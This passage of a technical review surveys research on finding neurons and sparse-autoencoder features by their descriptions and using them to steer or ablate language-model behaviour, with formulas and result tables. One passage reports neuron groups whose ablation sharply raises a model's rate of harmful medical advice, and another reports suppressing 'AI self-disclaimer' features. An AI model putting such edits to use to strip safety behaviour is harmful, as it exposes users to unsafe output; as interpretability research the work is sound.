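### The same error with a different prompt

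Sandoval studied the same mistake in the same model and found that it depends on the wording of the prompt. The model always answered incorrectly when the question came between "Q:" and "A:", and always correctly when the question was followed by "Answer:". The paper reports 1,000 trials of each format, but the model always picked its most likely next token, so these trials are mostly repetitions of one result. The paper also labels its formats inconsistently, as an appendix gives the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that should produce correct answers. Even so, if small changes in wording can matter this much, Monitor's gain of 21 points may not carry over to other ways of asking the question.

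Sandoval also tried to correct the error by changing individual neurons. He selected eight neurons in layers 7 to 15 that were more active with a failing prompt than with a working one. He then moved their activations towards their values with the working prompt, by up to ten times the difference, but the model never gave the right answer. Copying layer 10's attention output from the working prompt corrected the answer every time.

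These findings do not contradict Monitor's result. Sandoval used eight neurons, far fewer than 500, and chose them by activation instead of by description. Most also had nearly the same activation with both prompts, so there was almost no difference to amplify. Such a comparison would not reveal a neuron that contributes equally to the model's reasoning in both formats, just as Huang and colleagues' test would not reveal a neuron that fires on every country.

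Sandoval's correction was also narrow. Only two of the five pairs of numbers he tried produced the error (9.8 with 9.11, and 10.9 with 10.11), and copying the attention output corrected only the first. Monitor's experiment covers many more comparisons but gives less detail about how the error arises.

### Why the tests disagree

The three main experiments differ in nearly every respect:

| | Hernandez and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Monitor |
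|---|---|---|---|
| Model | ResNet18 | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Choice of neurons | keywords, then a test of each neuron | ranking by description and score | 500 nearest to the query |
| Neurons changed | 8 or 13 | 1% to 100% of a given set | up to 500 |
| Change | set to zero | swapped with another prompt's values | set to zero |
| Sign of success | fewer errors | the other prompt's answer | fewer errors |

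The criterion for success probably matters most. In the two experiments that used zeroing, the model already had the ability it needed, but something was interfering with it. Zeroing only had to weaken the interference, so it could succeed even if it removed just part of the unwanted signal and many of the chosen neurons were irrelevant. The test used by Huang and colleagues required the chosen neurons to carry enough information to replace one specific answer with another. If the information about Canada is spread over a thousand neurons, swapping a hundred of them will usually leave the answer as "Ottawa".

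Setting a neuron's activation to zero can put the model in a state it never encounters in normal use, because the activation may seldom be zero otherwise. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this can lower performance for reasons unrelated to what the neurons do, and avoids the problem by swapping in activations from another input. The objection is weaker for the results from Hernandez and colleagues and from Monitor, because performance rose in both cases, and random damage seldom makes a model more accurate. Random damage could still help if the model makes a systematic mistake and the damage disrupts it.

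Changing the neurons' activations in other ways can help test whether Monitor's result came from zeroing putting the model in an unnatural state. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses zeroing and three alternatives: setting neurons to their average activation over other prompts, to their activations from a different prompt, or to their activations from one deliberately chosen prompt. If accuracy on number comparisons also rose when the Bible neurons were held at their average, the unnatural state would be a less likely explanation.

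The experiments also differ in how far they separate choosing neurons from testing them. Monitor's team and Hernandez and colleagues both used the test material for some of their choices, which probably makes their gains look larger. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* separated the two steps more carefully. It identified the most important 0.1% of neurons on one task, measured the effect of changing them on different tasks, and left out every case where the two tasks were the same. A similar test of a description search would fix the query and the number of neurons before looking at the questions.

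Monitor used Transluce's newer descriptions instead of GPT-4's, and better descriptions may account for some of its success. Running the swapping test on Transluce's descriptions would show how much.

### Newer tests on single neurons and small groups

Puri and colleagues have tested single neurons on a larger scale. Their fourth measure, faithfulness, asks whether changing one unit makes the model write about the concept in its description. They had Gemma 2 2B continue random passages while they multiplied a neuron's activation by various factors, including negative ones. A language model then judged how many of the continuations expressed the concept. If R₀ is that share with the neuron set to zero and R the highest share for any factor, then

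faithfulness = (R − R₀) ÷ (1 − R₀)

or zero if R is below R₀. A value of 1 means that some factor made the concept appear in every continuation.

The averages for neurons in four layers were between 0.009 and 0.025. If a concept never appears when the neuron is off, a value of 0.01 means the concept appears in one continuation in a hundred at the best setting. Sparse autoencoder features for the same model averaged about 0.17.

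The method partly explains why the neurons scored so low. Multiplying an activation that is close to zero has little effect, and most neurons probably barely activate on a random passage. For SAE features, Puri and colleagues used multiples of the highest activation they had seen, which always produces a large change. The measure also can't detect neurons that suppress a concept, as the team acknowledges. Still, the result suggests that a user who takes one neuron from a search and increases its activation will usually see no effect.

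Some single neurons have clear effects. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used attribution, which estimates each neuron's contribution to the answer from its activation and the model's gradients, and found 257 neurons with high scores. They read Transluce's descriptions of these neurons and picked out 23 that seemed particularly meaningful, in six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

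To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state", and the changes matched the groups' names. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. One neuron in the "say a capital" group, described as responding to "is" in connection with state capitals, was enough by itself to change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

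This contrasts with Huang and colleagues, who found no single neuron with such an effect, though they used an older model and a different kind of change. It also shows that Transluce's descriptions can be accurate about what a neuron does. But Arora and colleagues started from 257 neurons that already seemed to matter, so they did not test what a search of the whole database would return. Their results suggest that such a search would miss many relevant neurons. They singled out the descriptions of only 9% of the high-scoring neurons as particularly meaningful. Even among these, the description of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un", and the description of one "Dallas" neuron is mainly about Houston. Searches for "Austin" and "Dallas" could easily rank these neurons too low to return them.

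*ADAG* (2026), a later paper by the same team, automated the grouping and wrote new descriptions based on what each group responds to and which next words it promotes. The team divided the neurons for the state-capital questions into 64 groups and set each group to zero. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% for the Dallas question, and setting most groups to zero barely changed this. A few groups had large effects that fitted their labels. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.

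The labels were less reliable in a harder case. The team studied a prompt that sometimes gets the same model to give harmful medical advice, which it did in 28% of its answers. They divided the relevant neurons into 20 groups, then set each group to zero or doubled its activations. The paper gives results for five of them:

| Label of the group | Neurons | Harmful answers, group at zero | Harmful answers, group doubled |
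|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

All five groups affect the model's behaviour, but their labels do not reliably predict how. Removing the "pills safety redirect" group more than triples the rate of harmful answers, which fits its label. Removing the "medication safety deflection" group, whose label means almost the same thing, stops the harmful answers altogether. Removing the "unsafe pill advice framing" group doubles the rate of harmful answers, although its label suggests that removing it would make the model safer. A search for "medication safety" would probably return both safety groups, and a user who strengthened or weakened them together would combine opposite effects.

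One possible reason is that the team labelled the neurons by their role just before the model starts its answer, but applied the edits to every token. A group of neurons might make a cautious opening word more likely and still contribute to harmful advice later in the answer.

Ordinary neuron descriptions have a similar limitation, because they come from passages around the point where a neuron fires. Arora and colleagues measured how far a neuron's causes and effects extend in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's firing only in the first three layers. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to a predicted word was at an earlier position in the text more than half the time. The passages used to describe such a neuron can show where it fires, but they provide little evidence of how it affects the words that follow.

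## Whether SAE features chosen by description can steer the model

SAE features did much better than neurons in Puri and colleagues' faithfulness test, so they looked like the better choice for steering. Researchers disagree about how often steering a feature produces the concept named in its description, and much of the argument is about one benchmark.

### Scoring features against their own descriptions

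*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE features with several other ways of making a language model write about a given concept. The concepts come from Neuronpedia's descriptions of features in Google's Gemma 2 models, so each concept is paired with a feature. For Gemma-2-9B there are 1,000 pairs, from layers 20 and 31.

The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and another language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether the concept is present, whether the answer responds to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

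score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is zero if any rating is zero, so a feature can score above zero only if it brings in the concept and the model still follows the instruction. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a later study that uses the same scoring, gives two examples. With an "alcohol" feature raised, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about drinking. This answer got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives a score of 1.5. With a "China" feature raised, the model answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. This answer also got 2 for the concept, but it got 0 for the instruction, so its score was 0.

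The average scores for Gemma-2-9B were:

| Method | What it uses | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | a written instruction to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | a trained edit to the model's activity | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | fine-tuning of a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | one direction trained to detect and to steer | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | average activity with the concept minus average activity without it | 0.322 | 0.158 |
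| SAE feature | the feature that has the description | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | the feature that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |

The features averaged 0.191, about what they would get if one answer in five scored 1 and the rest scored 0. Prompting scored more than five times as high. Jørgensen and Hansen consider that comparison a little unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. But even the difference in means, which takes only a subtraction, beat the features at layer 20.

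In AxBench, Wu and colleagues started from a feature and used its own description as the concept, so the benchmark does not test free-text search, which starts from the user's words and has to find a feature. This makes the benchmark easier than a search in one respect, because it removes every error that comes from matching the query. It is also harder in another respect, because it allows only one feature per concept, while a user who gets twenty hits can try several and keep the best.

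Wu and colleagues partly blame the poor scores on the quality of the descriptions, but the last row of the table suggests there is another cause. For SAE-A, they ignored the descriptions and chose the feature whose activations best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. These features steered the model no better than those chosen by description, so a feature may be a poor choice for steering even with an accurate description of what it detects.

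### Detecting a concept and promoting it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench mostly tested the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which make certain words more likely. They score each feature for both roles.

Both scores start from a list of tokens that the feature's decoder vector d, which steering adds to the model's activity, seems to favour. A technique called the logit lens applies the model's final normalisation, LN, to the vector and multiplies the result by the matrix U that the model uses to turn its last layer's activity into a score for every token:

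token scores = Uᵀ · LN(d)

Let L be the 20 tokens with the highest scores. For the input score, Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 sentences on which the feature fires strongly, and collected the token in each sentence where it fires most. If T is the set of these tokens, then

input score = number of tokens in T that are also in L ÷ number of tokens in T

For the output score, they gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and raised the feature by ten times the activation of the most active feature on that text. They then looked at the token from L that the model ranked highest as the next word. If r is its rank, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, then

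P = (1 − r/V) · p

output score = P with the feature raised − P without it

The vocabulary is so large that the bracket is close to 1 for any likely token, so in practice the output score is roughly how much the feature raises the probability of the token it promotes most.

Feature 9508 in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary", and "primary" in various spellings tops its list of tokens. Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues raised it moderately, the model continued "She saw a" with a sentence about a teacher. When they raised it a lot, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if the last word had been "primary". Later layers seem to use the feature as a sign that the current word is "primary" and predict what usually comes next, so raising it doesn't make the model write "primary".

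Feature 8827 in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its tokens are forms of "hair", and steering with the feature at a suitable strength made the model write fluently about a girl whose hair was a mess. Since the feature doesn't fire most strongly on "hair", its exemplars must highlight other words. If these are words that often precede "hair", such as "curly", an explainer might describe the feature as responding to adjectives, and a search for "hair" could miss it.

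The two roles mostly occur at different depths. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the reverse was true. Both scores were low in the layers between. Layer 20 is just before the midpoint of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers, so many of AxBench's features from that layer probably had little direct effect on the next word.

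Some features that score well on both can still steer the model towards a related concept instead. Raising a feature for "contact" made the model write repeatedly about "lenses", and raising one for "mission" produced "statement". A high output score shows only that the feature promotes at least one of its 20 tokens. That token may not fit the description, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the model will write about the described concept.

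### What the filter leaves out

To test the output score on AxBench, Arad and colleagues dropped every feature below a threshold and averaged the scores of the rest:

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The best averages, 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, are about three times the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported in the original benchmark. Much of that improvement was there before any filtering, as the features already scored 0.293 and 0.387 without a threshold. Filtering raised those scores by 86% at layer 20 and by only 21% at layer 31.

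Part of the difference in starting points may come from the instructions, which Arad and colleagues had to sample again, or from their use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. The order of averaging may matter too. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the ratings for each answer and then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers and then took the harmonic mean, which always gives an equal or higher score. For example, an answer that is all about the concept but ignores the instruction might get ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and one that follows the instruction but leaves out the concept might get 0, 2 and 2. Each answer has a harmonic mean of 0, so AxBench's method gives 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, and therefore a score of 1.2, although neither answer both follows the instruction and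 includes the concept.

At layer 31, the filtered features score 0.470, higher than ReFT-r1's 0.401, and at layer 20 they score 0.546, not far below LoRA's 0.602. But the figures for these two trained methods come from the original benchmark and might have been higher under the newer scoring.

Filtering removes concepts as well as features, because each concept in AxBench has only one feature. Arad and colleagues do not report how many concepts remained, but their averages set a limit. No score can be negative, so the average over all pairs is at least the share of pairs kept multiplied by the average of those pairs. At layer 20 and the highest threshold, this gives

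share kept ≤ 0.293 ÷ 0.546 ≈ 0.54

At least 46% of the concepts at layer 20 must therefore have lost their feature, and by the same calculation at least 18% at layer 31. The true losses may be much larger. In random samples from all layers, a threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60% of features.

The filter does not make any feature steer better. Over the full set of concepts, the layer 20 average is still 0.293 or less, since a dropped concept contributes nothing unless another feature takes its place. But the output score is useful for checking search results. It needs one run of the model per feature and took about six seconds on one graphics processor, so checking twenty hits would take about two minutes. The user could also see when none of the hits is likely to work. In a separate experiment, Arad and colleagues showed that the score picks out better features. They counted how often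 the steered text contained any of a feature's 20 tokens. The average rose from between 0.5 and 0.6 per text to between 1.1 and 1.4 at the strictest threshold, while dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen instead replaced the descriptions. They used posts from eleven question-and-answer forums on Stack Exchange, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post and each feature of Gemma-2-9B, they calculated the share of tokens on which the feature was active. If this share was above a threshold τ, they counted the feature as predicting the tag. They tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and used the best one for each feature-tag pair.

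They rated each pair with a calibrated version of F1:

calibrated F1 = 2·TP ÷ (2·TP + w·FP + FN)

w = [(1 − π₀) ÷ π₀] × [π ÷ (1 − π)]

Here TP counts posts with the tag on which the feature passes the threshold, FP counts posts without the tag on which it passes, and FN counts posts with the tag on which it doesn't. π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a constant that Jørgensen and Hansen set to 0.001. The weight w makes scores comparable between common and rare tags, and the low π₀ penalizes false positives heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10.

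Suppose 100 posts have that tag. One feature passes the threshold on 40 of them and on 10 other posts, and a second passes on 25 of them and no others. The first has the higher ordinary F1 (0.53 against 0.40), but the second has the higher calibrated F1 (0.40 against 0.33). Jørgensen and Hansen suspect that being strict about false positives helps because users often don't tag topics they mention only in passing. A high penalty for false positives favours a high threshold, which a feature passes only if it is active through much of a post, as it would be if the tag were the main topic.

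They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the best 50 pairs per forum. On several forums, the resulting features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting was still better overall, but the gap almost closed on the concept rating alone, so the features mostly produced the topics in their tags and lost points on fluency or on following the instruction.

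The comparison with LoRA favours the features in two ways. First, the LoRA score is from AxBench, where the concepts were Neuronpedia descriptions, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested their features on tags, which are simpler. Prompting scored higher with tags than with Neuronpedia's descriptions, so LoRA might have too. Second, the features are the best matches from an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, while AxBench's methods were tested on whatever concepts its sample contained. Fifty pairs from each of eleven forums make at most 550 pairs for a layer, enough to label about 0.4% of its features, so most queries to such a database would return no match.

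Overfitting is less of a concern, because Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their settings on layer 32 and seven forums and saw mostly similar results on layer 17 and the other four forums. But the method did not work well with a published set of autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Monitor edits.

The judge may also have underrated some features. A feature labeled "training" made the model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and one labeled "spain" made it write a code comment in Spanish. Both features got 0 for their concept. Neither answer is good, but both are related to the feature's label.

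Jørgensen and Hansen's ablation experiments, which removed or replaced one part of the method at a time, help to show whether AxBench's low scores were due to its labels or its features. They compared the features their method selected with randomly selected ones, using the original Neuronpedia descriptions for both. The selected features steered better, even when the selection didn't use the output score. Since the descriptions came from the same source, the choice of feature must account for some of the improvement over AxBench.

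The descriptions may still have affected the result, though. Features that closely follow a popular topic are probably easier to describe, so the selected features may have had more accurate Neuronpedia descriptions than the random ones. Comparing the same features under both kinds of label would isolate the effect of the wording.

Removing the output score from the method made only a modest difference, which is surprising given Arad and colleagues' results. This may be because the two filters overlap. A feature that stays active through a whole post about baseball may represent the topic of the text, and a model that represents its topic as baseball will tend to keep writing about it. The feature for "primary" responds to a single word, so it would not have this effect. If this is right, descriptions of broad topics are a better basis for steering than descriptions of particular words.

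### Accurate labels with unexpected effects

A feature that is easy to interpret seems to be only somewhat more likely to steer well. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Jørgensen and Hansen cite, found some correlation between how interpretable features are and how useful they are for steering. The correlation was clearest in one type of autoencoder with very few active features per token. AxBench used autoencoders with more active features because those were the ones with descriptions on Neuronpedia, which could have lowered their scores. But Jørgensen and Hansen found only a small difference in steering between autoencoders with few and many active features.

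A small study of GPT-2 small found that the features that looked most specific to a concept had less effect than others. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, gave the model sentences of the form "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". He trained a small autoencoder on layer 9 and picked ten features, each of which fired much more when a certain name was the right answer than when it was the repeated name. The ratio of the two average activations is the feature's selectivity. He then ablated each feature and measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell, in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

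| Name | Selectivity | Fall in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| James | 14.2 | 0.64 |
| Carol | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| David | 11.3 | 0.56 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

The correlation between selectivity and effect is −0.56. With only ten features, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Without Sid's and Eve's features, it shrinks to −0.24. The least selective feature, Dan's, has the third-smallest effect. This is too little evidence to conclude that selective features are worse for editing, but it also gives no reason to prefer the most selective one.

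Another of Munigety's results shows more directly the risk of choosing features by what they respond to. When he reworded the sentences, all ten features still fired strongly on their names, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. For Sid's feature it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A description such as "the name Sid as the recipient" would have been just as accurate for the new sentences, but it would not have shown that ablating the feature now had little effect.

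A feature's effect can also change with the strength of the edit. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature of the small chat model Qwen3-1.7B they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer". It was strongly active when the model wrote sentences like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They added the feature's direction at several strengths while the model answered questions such as "Are you sentient?" For scale, a strength of 500 is about a third of the average size of the model's activity at that layer.

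| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer both when the feature was suppressed and when it was strengthened. From the label, a user would expect strengthening to make them more common, or at least no rarer. At +500 the model often adopted a contemplative voice, with sentences such as "I ponder on the nature of thought and the implications of self-examination".

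However, much of the steered text was poor. Common checks for broken output, which look for very short answers and repeated words, flagged none of the 96 answers at +500. But a stricter check, for repeated phrases and a narrow vocabulary, passed only 12 of them, compared with 89 without steering. The change of voice on Qwen is therefore partly due to steering damaging the model's output.

In a cleaner example from Gemma-2-2B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen moderately suppressed a feature with a similar label. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, while answers in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. Nearly 89% of these answers passed the stricter check. Someone who suppressed this feature to remove disclaimers would have eliminated about a third of them and also changed how the model refers to itself.

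Such switches may be uncommon. Another Qwen feature, labeled as being about humans creating art, behaved more predictably. The share of answers with words such as "consciousness" and "meaning" rose from zero under strong suppression to 98.6% at a strength of +500. The researchers also screened the 50 features that best distinguished Qwen's introspective answers and found no other coherent switch. But Qwen's text had usually degenerated by the time steering was strong enough to change its voice, so the screen could have missed some switches.

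### Steering with one hit or several

A search returns a list, so the user has to decide how many of its features to steer. The size of the edit grows with the number. If k decoder vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, adding each of them at strength α changes the model's activity by

α√k

An edit with three features is therefore about 1.7 times as large as an edit with one, and an edit with fifty is about seven times as large. To keep the total edit at a size A that the model can tolerate, each of the k features can have a strength of only A/√k.

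This gives a rough rule for when a longer list helps. Suppose that m of the k features promote the concept equally well, the others do nothing for it, and the effects add up. Compared with one good feature at full strength, the whole set then has an effect of

m ÷ √k

A set of 16 features matches a single good feature if four of the 16 are good, and a set of 50 needs at least eight good ones to do as well. If a share p of the features is good, a single feature chosen without testing has an average effect of p. The whole set has an effect of pk ÷ √k = p√k, which is larger for any list of two or more. Under these assumptions, a user who can't test the features should steer with several of them. A user who can test them should find a good one and add others only if they help.

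False hits matter less in ablation, because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, while steering adds a push for every feature on the list, whether or not it is relevant to the prompt. This may be another reason Monitor uses more matches to weaken a concept than to strengthen one.

The effects of real features do not simply add up, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's other main experiment shows. They used three Qwen features labelled as being about philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers, and wonder and the cosmos. Each on its own affected the model's answers to introspective questions, and suppressing any one of them at −500 left instructions for making tomato soup or changing a tyre intact. When they suppressed all three at −500, the soup recipe kept its layout but lost much of its content, with code-like placeholders such as "Vc. 100+" replacing quantities and other details.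 A strict automatic check found such placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, including 4 of the 12 recipes.

The size of the edit doesn't explain the placeholders. Suppressing the philosophy feature alone at −1,000 disturbs the model's activity by about the same amount, but it produced placeholders in only 1 of 90 answers. Random directions of that size produced them in 6 of 2,400. The researchers also suppressed five other sets of three features, matched for size and overlap, and found no placeholders in 360 answers. Depending on the set, between 8% and 54% of these answers degenerated in other ways, compared with 4% for the original three. The original set differed in the kind of damage it caused, and none of its three labels is related to recipes.

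The same thing happened in Gemma-2-2B when the researchers strengthened three features together. At +200, 58.3% of the answers about soup, engines and tyres degenerated, compared with 1.7% for random directions with the same total size and none when they strengthened one of the features alone at that strength. A user who tests every hit separately and then steers them all at once could therefore still break the model on tasks unrelated to the query.

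Steering more features can also weaken the effect on the target behaviour. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models that stick to a memorised answer when the text in the prompt gives a different one. Existing methods steer dozens of features per layer, chosen because their activations correlate with following the text. When the researchers steered these features one at a time in layers 30 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, most had a weak effect, but some single features corrected more answers than the full set did. In layer 30, the best feature ranked fairly low, so a short list would have missed it and a list long enough to include it also included many weak features.

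One good feature was still not the best solution. The researchers raised each candidate separately, recorded which other features became more active as a result, and favoured those that many candidates activated. For Gemma-2-9B this left eight features in several layers, and steering all eight worked better than steering any one of them. It also beat SPARE, the strongest of the methods that steer a large set:

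| Gemma-2-9B | SPARE | Eight selected features |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts resolved, first dataset | 69.5% | 79.3% |
| Conflicts resolved, second dataset | 43.0% | 75.8% |
| Answers still correct without a conflict, first dataset | 76.8% | 99.2% |
| Answers still correct without a conflict, second dataset | 95.3% | 95.5% |

On the first dataset, steering the large set made almost a quarter of the model's otherwise correct answers wrong, while steering the eight features made fewer than 1% wrong. The advantage was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, where the selected features resolved 50.7% of the conflicts in that dataset and SPARE resolved 48.8%.

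Zhang and colleagues started from features that correlated with the behaviour they wanted. A description search has no such evidence, so its list may well contain even more features that contribute nothing. The user can test the hits in a similar way, by steering each one on a few prompts. They can then start with the best and add another only if the answers improve and the model still handles unrelated tasks, such as the soup recipe, properly.

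## Writing descriptions that make the search more accurate

Researchers have tried to improve descriptions by giving the explainer evidence other than exemplars, storing several descriptions for each unit, and testing descriptions before storing them. All three methods change the text in the index, and therefore which units a query returns.

Cost limits how much work a builder can put into each description. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that its method could describe 1.5 million features for $1,300 to $8,500, depending on the explainer model, or about 0.1 to 0.6 cents each. At those prices, describing the 8.6 million neurons that Neuronpedia (2026) announced in November would cost $7,500 to $49,000. Swift and Psounis, who lacked usable descriptions for most of their top features, call the cost of generating new ones a barrier.

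### Describing what a unit promotes

A description based on exemplars covers what a unit responds to, so a search for units that promote a concept can miss some of them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of describing a unit's effect on the output. VocabProj applies the logit lens to the unit's vector and gives the explainer the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange runs the model on 32 short random passages, with and without the unit held at a high activation, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

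One feature fires on text about competition in business and finance, and strengthening it makes words about war more likely. It seems to help the model write phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A search for "war" would probably miss this feature if its description in the index covered only the text it fires on.

The team tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to its description and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, the subject model continued openings such as "I think" while the researchers strengthened the unit or one of two random units. A judge then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. These are the pass rates for SAE features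 from the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Basis of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| VocabProj | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| TokenChange | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| All the evidence in one prompt | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| The three descriptions joined together | 39.1% | 55.5% |

Descriptions of effects did much worse on the input test, and here they had little or no advantage on the output test. Their advantage on the output test was clearer for features of Gemma 2's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. VocabProj descriptions passed for 56.5% of those features, compared with 49.2% for descriptions based on exemplars.

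Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the exemplar and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features. The two were similar in 41% of cases, and in 23% the VocabProj description was a more general version of the same concept. In the other 36%, they described different things. For one feature, the exemplar description was "references to political events and milestones", while the VocabProj description was about days, weeks and months. A search for "weekends" could find this feature only through its VocabProj description.

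VocabProj also works for units without exemplars. The team took 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia had classed as dead and built prompts from the tokens and descriptions that the two methods produced. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. Many of these prompts contained only one ordinary token, so the features may still do little in normal text, but a search could return them.

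For the MLP features of Gemma 2 2B, collecting the evidence with VocabProj took about 140 times less computation than finding exemplars, and with TokenChange about 390 times less, although the explainer still has to write every description. The main drawback for steering is that the team did not distinguish concepts a unit promotes from concepts it suppresses, so a user who strengthens a unit found this way could get less of the concept.

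A builder can check descriptions of effects with intervention scoring, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced. Let z be the description, i a continuation that the model writes with the unit strengthened, and g one that it writes normally. A second model reads each continuation, followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and assigns a probability p to the description coming next. The score is the average over many prompts of

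log p(z | i) − log p(z | g)

If the probability of "fruits and vegetables" is 0.02 after the steered text and 0.002 after the normal text, the difference in log probability is log 10, or about 2.3. A score of zero means that the description is no more probable after the steered text than after the normal text.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, this score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score, which tests descriptions of what activates a feature. One feature there makes the model write words about reputation, but the team found no simple description of the text that activates it. Removing every unit with a poor exemplar-based description could therefore remove some of the units that are easiest to describe by their effects.

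### Storing several meanings

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, 2025) write five descriptions per unit to capture more than one meaning of a polysemantic unit. They collect 1,000 passages from the top 1% of the unit's activations, embed them, and group them into five clusters. An explainer then describes each cluster from its 20 strongest passages. OpenAI had labelled one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

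Kopf and colleagues measured how often a unit fires more strongly on text written to fit a description than on other text. Chance would give a value of 0.5.

| Units | Best of the five | Average of the five | Earlier single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
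| Gemma SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Taking the best of five attempts raises the score even if the descriptions are meaningless. When the team paired GPT-2 XL neurons with descriptions of other neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single descriptions. The neurons' own descriptions reached 0.85, so the improvement is real for those neurons, but there is no sign of one for SAE features.

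A query can match any of a unit's five descriptions, so one good description is enough for the search to find the unit, but each bad one adds another chance of a false match. In the earlier invented example, 0.1% of Llama's neurons responded to the concept and precision was one third. Suppose that storing five descriptions raises the share of responsive neurons found from 50% to 80%, but also raises the share of other neurons that match by mistake from 0.1% to 0.5%. The search then returns 367 responsive neurons and about 2,290 others, and precision falls to 0.14.

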